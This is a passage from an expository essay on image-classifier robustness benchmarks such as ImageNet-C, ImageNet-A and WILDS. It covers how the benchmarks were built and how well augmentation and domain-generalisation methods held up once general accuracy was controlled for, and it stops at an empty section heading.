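# The lasting value of robustness benchmarks after large-scale pretraining overtook robustness methods

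## The claim that benchmarks outlast methods, and the background to it

Robustness benchmarks for computer vision are sets of test images that measure how well a model recognises pictures unlike the ones it learned from. Researchers built most of the well-known sets between about 2016 and 2021, and devised training methods to raise scores on them in the same years. Models trained on images from across the web then outperformed many of the models trained with those methods. This seems to fit a broader claim about machine learning, that datasets tend to outlast the techniques people invent to do well on them.

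The programs in question are image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "canoe" or "tiger cat". Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers show the network a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce its mistakes. They then score it on a test set, pictures kept out of training. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule shared by many groups. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how a community reduces results to a single score and treats the top scorers as the state of the art.

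The central benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet, which dates from 2009. Its makers scraped pictures from Flickr and general web searches, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the object its label named. "ImageNet" usually refers to a 2012 selection with 1,000 classes, more than a million training images and 50,000 validation images. The validation images serve as the test set in practice because the official test labels are not public (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). An annual contest on ImageNet data began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The neural network AlexNet won it in 2012, and the field turned to neural networks soon after.

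### Robustness research between 2016 and 2021

High accuracy on a test set is evidence that a model will do well on more pictures of the same kind. ImageNet's makers asked for photographs and ruled out paintings and drawings, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has been trained on almost no cartoons of, say, lighthouses. Researchers call this kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on a distribution shift, and they call the cartoon out-of-distribution. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set, so the same cartoon is not out-of-distribution for a model trained on the whole web.

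*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists distribution shift as one of five research problems concerning accidents. Formally, a model learns from a distribution p₀ and then works on a possibly different distribution p\*, for which its users have few or no labels. They want it to perform well on p\* most of the time and to give some signal when it performs badly. The lack of such a signal was the more worrying gap. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human looks at the case.

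Over the next five years, researchers produced measurements (new test sets and ways of interpreting scores) and methods (changes to training or architecture meant to make models more robust), often in the same paper. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced four datasets and used them to test larger models, self-attention layers, pretraining on more labelled images, and data augmentation, which distorts training images to make them more varied. It also introduced a new augmentation technique. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the error on renditions only to 62.8%, while combining two augmentation methods reduced it to 53.2%. Nothing tested helped consistently across every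 kind of shift, but in 2020 a robustness specialist could reasonably think that clever methods were beating larger datasets.

Pretraining changed this. A pretrained model first learns from a broad body of data and then adapts to a particular task. The best-known early example is the language model BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in a 3.3-billion-word corpus of books and Wikipedia articles and trained a network to guess them. For each task, they then added one output layer and trained the model briefly on that task's examples, which took at most an hour on Google's specialised hardware. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks and beat many systems built for a single task. Similarly, in vision, models pretrained on web-scale image collections did better on many robustness test sets than the specialised methods had.

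Not all robustness researchers expected large-scale pretraining to solve the problem. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues named robustness as one of four open problems and warned that massive datasets were not enough, since models trained on internet data plus petabytes of driving footage still failed on rare road scenes. They proposed that researchers first build benchmarks with more extreme shifts, then use them to develop better methods.

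### The argument of Hendrycks and Woodside

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of both papers, set out the general claim in 2022 with Thomas Woodside in "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field", an essay for readers interested in AI safety. They observe that machine learning advances by metrics. A good metric turns a vague problem into a manageable one, lets people compare unlike approaches directly, and detects small improvements that can accumulate. They also describe periods of creative destruction, or "tsunamis", in which a new technology quickly replaces older ones. Algorithms, architectures and training techniques tend to be lost in these periods, while datasets, research ecosystems and safety culture survive. Language-processing techniques from before BERT are, in their words, "almost entirely irrelevant", and many vision techniques from before AlexNet have almost no influence on present work.

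Hendrycks and Woodside consider someone in the late 2000s who cares about AI safety. They find it very hard to imagine this person developing an algorithm that would still apply in 2022. But the person might have built a dataset that people would use far into the future, or drawn others into the subject. More safety researchers in 2009 would have meant more professors working on safety in 2022, and more students learning from them. Hendrycks and Woodside advise researchers who expect more upheavals to put more weight on datasets and on building a community. They suspected that reinforcement learning was due for an upheaval.

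A plausible reason for this is that scoring a classifier requires only its answers and the correct labels, so the same test can be used however the classifier works, whereas a training technique usually fits one sort of model. For example, in Hendrycks and Woodside's own account of object detection (finding where things are in a picture), deep learning completely replaced the earlier methods, but the scores from before and after the change can be plotted on one curve, with roughly the same slope throughout.

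The BERT example only partly supports the claim that benchmarks outlast methods. BERT's network is a Transformer, a design from 2017, and Devlin and colleagues describe their version as almost identical to the original. They also used an existing way of splitting words into pieces, an existing optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers), and an existing activation function (a small mathematical component inside the network) called GELU, which Hendrycks himself had published with Kevin Gimpel in 2016. BERT mostly replaced the engineering specific to each task. The evaluation side fits the claim better, since the eleven tasks BERT was tested on included datasets from 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2016. But many of those tasks belonged to a collection called GLUE, which soon became too easy for the pretrained models that followed. GLUE and its successor saturated, meaning that top models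 scored too high to be told apart, and people stopped using them, as Jason Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals*.

Machine translation went through a similar upheaval earlier, which Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe independently in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. At a workshop in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality kept rising as he fed a simple statistical system more text, up to well over a trillion words. Researchers had spent years trying to improve such systems with linguistic structure, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work left "no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics". This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that benchmarks outlast methods, but other evidence from translation is less clear. The field's standard metric, BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human reference translations, remained in use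 in the neural era even though studies had found that it did not always agree with human judges. Translation research also later produced the Transformer, one of the most durable methods in machine learning.

Hendrycks has a stake in the claim that benchmarks outlast methods, because it implies that his own datasets will last. A biographical note to the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* credits him with ImageNet-C, one of the main robustness test sets, and with MMLU and MATH, two widely used tests of language models. The essay advises readers to ask how a researcher's incentives line up with a belief. But Hendrycks also devised robustness methods, so the claim also implies that some of his own work won't last. The same note lists GELU, an activation function that is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim.

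The part about people is in tension with Hendrycks and Woodside's argument elsewhere in the essay that skills transfer poorly between paradigms and that many professors chosen for older expertise are no longer effective. If they are right, a safety researcher recruited in 2009 might have become a professor with the wrong training by 2022. Perhaps a concern for safety carries over even when technical skill does not. They don't say this, but the thought experiment depends on some such assumption.

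### Three ways to last, and what would count as evidence

"Survive" can mean at least three things, and ImageNet shows why they need separating. One is continued use, and ImageNet has clearly survived in that sense, since the original paper had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024. But use is weak evidence of quality. *Devising ML Metrics* points out that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that popular datasets tended to be versatile and to come with their own leaderboards. Neither feature guarantees that a score measures what people think it does.

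Continued validity means that a benchmark or method still measures or does what it was built for. ImageNet's record on this is mixed. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class, although scoring accepts only one answer. The "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, a small distribution shift inside the standard benchmark. Yet a test with bad labels can still rank models correctly. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports that accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but rankings do to a surprising degree. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures from scratch on a deliberately dissimilar dataset of noisy web images, the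 ranking stayed the same. Hardt adds that this is less reassuring for models trained on the web, since evaluators no longer know how much test-like material each model has seen.

Descent means that later work is built from a benchmark or method, even if nobody uses the original. For example, BERT is trained to predict hidden words in a text, an idea Devlin and colleagues took from the cloze test. Wilson Taylor published that test in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. A measurement tool became a training method 65 years later, so benchmarks and methods are not always clearly separate.

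With these senses in hand, the claim about robustness research comes apart into four, and each could be true without the others.

One part of the claim is that the methods stopped mattering. A higher score from a web-pretrained model does not establish this, because the old method might still improve that model. Testing this requires training the same pretrained model with and without the method. Some methods may also have had little robustness benefit to lose, because they raised accuracy on shifted images only by raising accuracy in general. To check for this, researchers compute effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on standard data predicts. The claim would be doubtful if current training recipes turned out to contain the old methods, perhaps under another name or for another purpose.

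The claim can also mean that the test sets kept mattering. Citations and appearances in results tables would show that the sets are still used, but not that they are still valid. To be valid, they would have to separate strong models from one another and rank them in the same order as fresh shifted data does. Saturation would count against validity. So would domain contamination, which occurs when the training data contains the same kind of image as the test set, even if it contains no copies of the test images. For example, a test set of drawings measures generalisation only if the model has seen few drawings in training.

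The claim that the habits kept mattering is harder to establish. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 language-processing researchers, many of whom dated the rise of benchmarks in their field to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Interviewees recalled that progress on part-of-speech tagging took about 20 years, while newer benchmarks are saturated within a few years or even months. The culture of benchmarking therefore outlives any one benchmark, but it is much older than robustness research and cannot be credited to it. Evidence for this part of the claim would have to involve a more specific practice, such as reporting several kinds of shift separately or checking a gain against what standard accuracy predicts. It would also have to show how the practice spread from one field to the other, through citations or through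 people who changed fields. If language researchers arrived at the same practice on their own, the claim fails, however common the practice is.

The last is that the pattern generalises beyond vision, and the main problem here is selection bias. We remember ImageNet from the late 2000s because it survived. The commonly used image collections it displaced were far smaller. LabelMe had 37,000 images, PASCAL VOC 30,000 and Caltech 101 about 9,000. A safety researcher of that period with an ordinary budget would more likely have built a dataset of that size. Hendrycks and Woodside compare the typical method with the exceptional dataset. A fair test would compare the shares of datasets and methods from the same years that remain in use, but their essay doesn't give these figures.

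## How the robustness test sets were built

Most of the well-known robustness test sets reuse ImageNet's class names but differ in where their difficult pictures come from. Researchers distorted ImageNet photographs, repeated ImageNet's collection process, kept only pictures that a model misclassified, or collected kinds of pictures that ImageNet lacks. The procedure affects how long a set can stay useful, because it determines what a low score means and how much the set depends on the models of its time.

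### ImageNet-C: distorted photographs

Much robustness research in the late 2010s concerned adversarial examples, pictures altered by tiny, carefully computed amounts so that a classifier fails. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, studied ordinary damage instead, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. They define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as the average, over a set of common corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where x is a picture and y is its correct label. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst case, the lowest accuracy that any small alteration can cause.

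To approximate that set, they devised 15 algorithms that each imitate one kind of damage:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption algorithms has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to severe. Applying all 75 combinations to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives 3.75 million test images, each with its original label. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list so that researchers could not pick the corruptions that suited their method.

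Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The scoring rule adjusts for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors. If E(f, c, s) is the share of pictures that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, then its corruption error (CE) is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The table shows an invented example with only two corruptions. Its error rates are averages over the five severities, which give the same ratios as the sums.

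| | Fog error | Brightness error | Plain average | Fog CE | Brightness CE | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 75 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Model B | 80% | 24% | 52% | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Model A has the lower plain average error, but Model B has the lower mCE. Model A removed 20 points of fog error, a quarter of AlexNet's error on fog, while Model B removed 16 points of brightness error, 40% of AlexNet's error on brightness. A point of brightness error counts twice as much as a point of fog error because AlexNet made half as many mistakes on brightness. The choice of baseline can therefore change a ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, but an always-wrong baseline would turn the mCE into the plain average and put Model A first.

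In the first results, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had an mCE of 76.7, meaning that its errors were, on average over the corruption types, about three-quarters of AlexNet's. It did best on brightness (57) and worst on frosted-glass blur (89). However, ResNet-50 also made far fewer mistakes on clean pictures, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. They concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed robustness to corruption in itself.

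Not all papers kept the original scoring rule. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, the original 15 plus four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied for tuning. ImageNet-C figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even though the images are mostly the same.

ImageNet-C's main bias is in the types of damage it includes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has three noises and four blurs but no occlusion (something blocking part of the object), translation or rotation. Since the mCE weights all types equally, noise and blur make up nearly half the score, regardless of how common they are in real photographs. The distortions are also simulated. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000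 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on synthetic blur tracked results on real blur. This supports the use of synthetic blur, but it doesn't show whether synthetic snow and frost are as reliable.

### ImageNetV2: a repeat of the original collection

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images for most of a decade. Choosing settings by their score on a fixed set of images can fit a model to those images without improving it on others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for this by building a second validation set as similar to the first as they could.

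Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, grids of 48 candidate pictures and asked which ones showed a given class. The instructions followed ImageNet's. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six original validation images, so that the selection frequencies of old and new pictures could be compared. For each of the 1,000 classes, they sampled ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and removed labelling mistakes by hand.

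Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the resulting 10,000 pictures. The best fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three possible parts: chance, overfitting to the old validation images, and a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Chance is too small, since a sample of 10,000 pins down accuracy to within about one point. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because researchers had tuned them against the old images for longest. The opposite happened. Across their models,

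new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a model at 60% falls to about 46%, a loss of nearly 14 points, while a model at 80% falls to about 69%, a loss of 11. The ranking of models hardly changed either. This doesn't rule out a kind of overfitting that costs every model the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves a difference between the pictures as the leading explanation.

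They tested that explanation by drawing two more sets from the same pool of candidates. All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
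| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how readily workers recognised the chosen pictures, and this step introduced ImageNetV2's bias. Engstrom and colleagues later identified statistical biases in how the set was built and estimated that correcting for them shrinks the drop to 3.6%, a figure that Hendrycks and colleagues cite in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. If that is right, most of the reported drop came from the sampling. The stable ranking of models is the more useful finding, since it does not depend on the size of the drop.

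### ImageNet-A: pictures that a model got wrong

Ordinary test pictures often contain shortcuts. Cows tend to stand in green pastures, so a classifier can recognise a cow partly by the grass. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted unaltered photographs on which simple cues like this fail, and they used a classifier to find them:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to mix up innocently. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another reveals less than mistaking a cat for a candle.
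2. They downloaded pictures of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had given them.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture. If any crop led to a correct answer, or if either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the picture.
4. They cut the remainder to a shortlist in which any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, appeared at most 15 times.
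5. Graduate students picked out clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifiers filtered them, 1,452 after the shortlist, and 80 after the students made their selection. The finished set has 7,500 photographs across all categories.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of the classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, while they estimate that their graduate students scored about 90%. The ResNet-50's low score was expected, since the filter removed nearly everything such a network could recognise. The low scores of other networks are more informative. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored around 2%, and the much older AlexNet scored 1.77%. Adversarial pictures computed against one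 model often fool only similar models, so Hendrycks and colleagues took these results as evidence that the networks of the time shared weaknesses.

But the dependence on ResNet-50 limits what the scores show. A classifier that makes as many mistakes as ResNet-50, but on different photographs, would do well on ImageNet-A without being more accurate overall. A higher score can therefore mean that a model is better or only that it makes different mistakes. The larger version of DeiT, a vision model built on the Transformer design, reached 28.2%, but that score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A score of 2% also doesn't estimate how often a classifier fails in use, because the ResNet-50 stage removed about nine in ten of the dragonfly photographs.

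### Sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints

ImageNet-Sketch tests classifiers on black-and-white sketches instead of photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They suspected that classifiers rely on small patches of colour and texture instead of an object's overall shape, and sketches have no colour and little natural texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, starting with 100 results per class, and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 remained, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies. The set has 50,000 pictures, the same number as the ImageNet validation set. AlexNet recognised 12.0% of them, compared with 56.5% of ordinary validation images.

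Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch to show that their training method worked at ImageNet's scale, and their paper's title names the method rather than the dataset. The method raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about one point.

ImageNet-R, one of the four datasets in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, extends the idea to paintings, embroidery, origami, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether classifiers can recognise objects from abstract depictions, as people can. They searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers select the correct matches using a modified version of ImageNetV2's interface, and had graduate students check the results. The set has 30,000 images in 200 classes. ResNet-50's jump in error from 7.9% to 63.9%, described earlier, was on this set.

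ImageNet-R's makers favoured objects that people often depict, so its classes are not a random sample of ImageNet's. Renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than renditions of radiators. The set also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, minus mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one wrongly collected class, so good results on both sets are not independent evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the improvement of a model pretrained on Instagram pictures, arguing that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains renditions.

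Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argue in *ObjectNet* that large vision datasets had lacked the controls that experimenters use to rule out other explanations for a result. A classifier might recognise chairs partly because people photograph them upright and indoors. To break such associations, Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers supply photographs with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints for the ObjectNet test set. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the set contains 50,000 pictures in 313 categories. Of those categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's and account for 18,574 pictures. Barbu and colleagues report that performance fell by 40–45% relative to other benchmarks.

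The controls may not have caused the whole drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes Barbu and colleagues for running recognition models meant for images with one main object on cluttered scenes with several. ImageNet pictures often show a single isolated object, so some of the drop may reflect clutter instead of viewpoint or background.

### WILDS: shifts from the field

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* by working with experts in each application to adapt ten existing datasets in which the shift comes from ordinary use. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as cameras or hospitals, and tests models on new domains or on the domain where they do worst. The team thought artificial shifts were useful for clean experiments but doubted that these were enough, since models that resist image corruptions may still fail on other shifts.

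iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and models must name one of 182 animal species. Lighting, angle and vegetation vary from camera to camera. A standard model scored 47.0 on new photographs from cameras it had trained on and 31.0 on unfamiliar cameras, using a measure (macro F1) that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Camelyon17 consists of 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital. The satellite dataset, FMoW, has 523,846 images and 62 types of building or land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and face images from 2016 onwards, with the score taken from the region of the world where they do worst. It fell from 48.6% to 32.3%.

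Koh and colleagues took unusual care over what these drops compare. Suppose a model trained to find wheat heads in European fields does worse in North America. The American fields might be harder for any model, perhaps because the wheat grows more densely, and comparing the two scores would then exaggerate the effect of the shift. A fairer comparison tests the model on the same American pictures as one trained partly on American data. WILDS makes this kind of comparison for FMoW. For iWildCam it relies on the random division of cameras, which should make the two groups about equally hard. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and its figure compares scores from different ones, so part of the 23-point drop could come from harder slides. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

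The same problem affects most of the ImageNet variants, because images such as ImageNet-A photographs or sketches have no clean counterparts. ImageNet-C largely avoids it because its test images are the clean validation images with corruptions added.

WILDS has a selection bias of its own. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. They left out others, including object recognition for driving across different locations and sentiment in Yelp reviews across users and time, because performance did not drop appreciably. WILDS can therefore show how well a model performs under harmful shifts, but not how common such shifts are.

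### Test-only sets and fixed training splits

The sets differ in one more respect, which mattered a great deal once models arrived that had trained on something other than ImageNet.

| Set | Labels | Training data supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch | All 1,000 ImageNet classes | None |
| ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R | 200 ImageNet classes | None |
| ObjectNet | 313 categories, 113 shared with ImageNet | None |
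| WILDS | Separate labels for each dataset | Fixed training set for each dataset |
| PACS | Seven classes of its own | Three of its four domains, in rotation |

Scoring a model on ImageNet-R requires only the model's choice among 200 class names. A standard ImageNet classifier produces a score for each of 1,000 classes, and the tester can ignore the other 800. How the model learned the names doesn't affect the scoring. ImageNet-C's protocol assumes training on ImageNet, but it permits any additional training sets and discourages training on the test corruptions. Nothing in the files enforces training on ImageNet, so a model that never trained on it can still get a score.

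The makers had more immediate reasons for this design. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test existing networks, and they warned that fitting the test corruptions directly would make a model look more robust than it was. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) likewise describes ImageNet-A as a test-only set. ObjectNet is the strictest, with a licence that forbids anyone from using it to tune the parameters of any model. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes its makers' argument that collecting training and test pictures separately may avoid correlations that large models can exploit but people can't detect. That argument applies to any model, whatever its training data, which may be why the design has remained useful.

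Li, Yang and colleagues introduced PACS, an older set, in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). It contains 9,991 pictures in seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). A researcher trains on three domains, setting aside a tenth of those pictures for validation, and tests on the whole of the fourth. The researcher repeats this with each domain held out and averages the four scores. Li and colleagues found that a simple baseline's performance fell by 20.2% on average in an unfamiliar domain, twice the drop on VLCS, an earlier set made up only of photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how DomainBed later combined PACS with similar sets, including Office-Home, which covers 65 kinds of household and office object.

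A PACS score measures how well a training procedure uses three given domains to prepare a model for a new fourth one. A model trained on the web has already seen sketches, so its score on the sketch domain doesn't measure this. PACS had a mild version of this problem from the beginning. The baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments was an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet's photographs, and it got 87.7% right when photographs were the held-out domain but only 54.1% when sketches were.

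WILDS falls between the two designs. Its images come from real applications, but it has official training sets, and its labels include wildlife species and land-use categories that an ImageNet classifier has no outputs for. A model trained elsewhere often needs further training on WILDS's own examples before it can be scored, so its score reflects that training as well as the original model.

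## What the training methods achieved once accuracy was controlled for

Researchers tried to raise scores on these test sets by changing either the training images or the loss function. Many of these methods raised scores, but much, though not all, of the apparent progress disappeared once researchers controlled for improvements in general accuracy.

### How the methods work

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network to lower its average error over all its training pictures. The network will learn any cue that lowers this average, including cues that fail on other pictures, such as the grass behind a cow.

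Data augmentation makes such cues less reliable by distorting the training pictures. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a technique of the same name with four steps:

1. Apply one to three random operations to a picture, such as rotating it or reducing its number of shades. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Average the three results with random weights, then blend the average with the original picture in a random proportion.
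3. Repeat the first two steps to get a second altered version.
4. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three pictures.

Long chains of distortions can make an object unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains adds variety while keeping the picture close to the original. The last step uses the training objective

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

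where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's predictions for the original and the two altered versions, y is the correct label, L is the usual penalty for mistakes, and λ sets how much consistency matters. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and it is zero when they agree.

AugMix excludes operations that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness, so that the benchmark still tests unfamiliar corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's types of corruption to very small images, most of the improvement came from varying the operations. Random chains of operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding mixing and the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

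Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant", while people tend to go by shape. In response, they trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, repainted in other styles to scramble texture but preserve shape, and it learned to recognise objects by shape.

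In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to distort training images. They took one network built to compress images and another built to sharpen them, and randomly altered their internal numbers, for example by setting some to zero or flipping their signs. The altered networks make an ordinary photograph look strange but recognisable, and the classifier trains on these outputs alongside the originals. An untrained network with random internal numbers worked about as well.

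Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks. For each training picture, it searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network on the altered picture. Formally, it minimises the average over training pictures of

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all alterations δ no larger than ε

where f is the network, x is the picture and ε is a limit on the size of the alteration. The search is expensive. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues put the increase in training time at about tenfold.

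The other two methods need training data already divided into domains, such as hospitals or countries. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains the network to produce features, its internal descriptions of a picture, for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every domain. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 95% of the pictures from one country but only 60% of those from another. IRM discourages the network from using grass because the best weight for it differs between the countries, while the best weight for the cow's outline may be the same in both.

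Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average, in practice by giving more weight to domains where the network does badly. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 4% at one hospital and 20% at another of the same size. Changing these to 1% and 22% would be an improvement under ERM, because the average error would fall from 12% to 11.5%, but not under group DRO, because the error at the worse hospital would rise from 20% to 22%.

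### The original gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compares the augmentation methods and adversarial training most directly, but it leaves out IRM and group DRO. All figures below are for a ResNet-50 except those in the last row, and lower is better in every column.

| Training | Clean error, 1,000 classes | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Clean error, 200 classes | ImageNet-R error |
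| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Ten times more labelled data | 22.4% | 65.8 | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Stylised images | 25.4% | 69.3 | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 21.7% | 69.3 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

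Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the mCE by almost a third. On a bigger network, ResNeXt-101, the combination reached an mCE of 44.5, lower than the 51.7 reached by the same architecture pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet-R, the Instagram model did much better, with an error rate of 24.2% compared with 47.9% for the augmented model, though the Instagram pictures may have included renditions.

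Adversarial training made a ResNet-50 worse on both benchmarks. On fog and contrast it made more mistakes than AlexNet.

These figures differ slightly from those in the AugMix paper, where the standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6, AugMix reaches 68.4 and stylised images reach 73.3. But the improvements are similar. AugMix lowered the mCE by 12.2 points in that paper and 11.4 in the figures above, and stylised images lowered it by 7.3 and 7.4. Gains are therefore safer to compare across papers than absolute scores.

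The table's last row makes it harder to credit AugMix's gain to the method, because a larger network with no robustness method did as well on ImageNet-R and was more accurate on ordinary photographs. A fairer comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. In the same paper, a standard ResNet-101 and the AugMix ResNet-50 both misclassified 7.1% of ordinary photographs in the 200 classes, and their error rates on ImageNet-R were 60.7% and 58.9%. This suggests that higher clean accuracy accounts for about three points of AugMix's five-point gain over the standard ResNet-50, leaving about two, though the split is rough because it rests on one pair of networks. Clean accuracy can't explain the combined method's gain, since the method made slightly more clean errors than the standard ResNet-50 but its error rate on ImageNet-R was 10.7 points lower.

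### Effective and relative robustness

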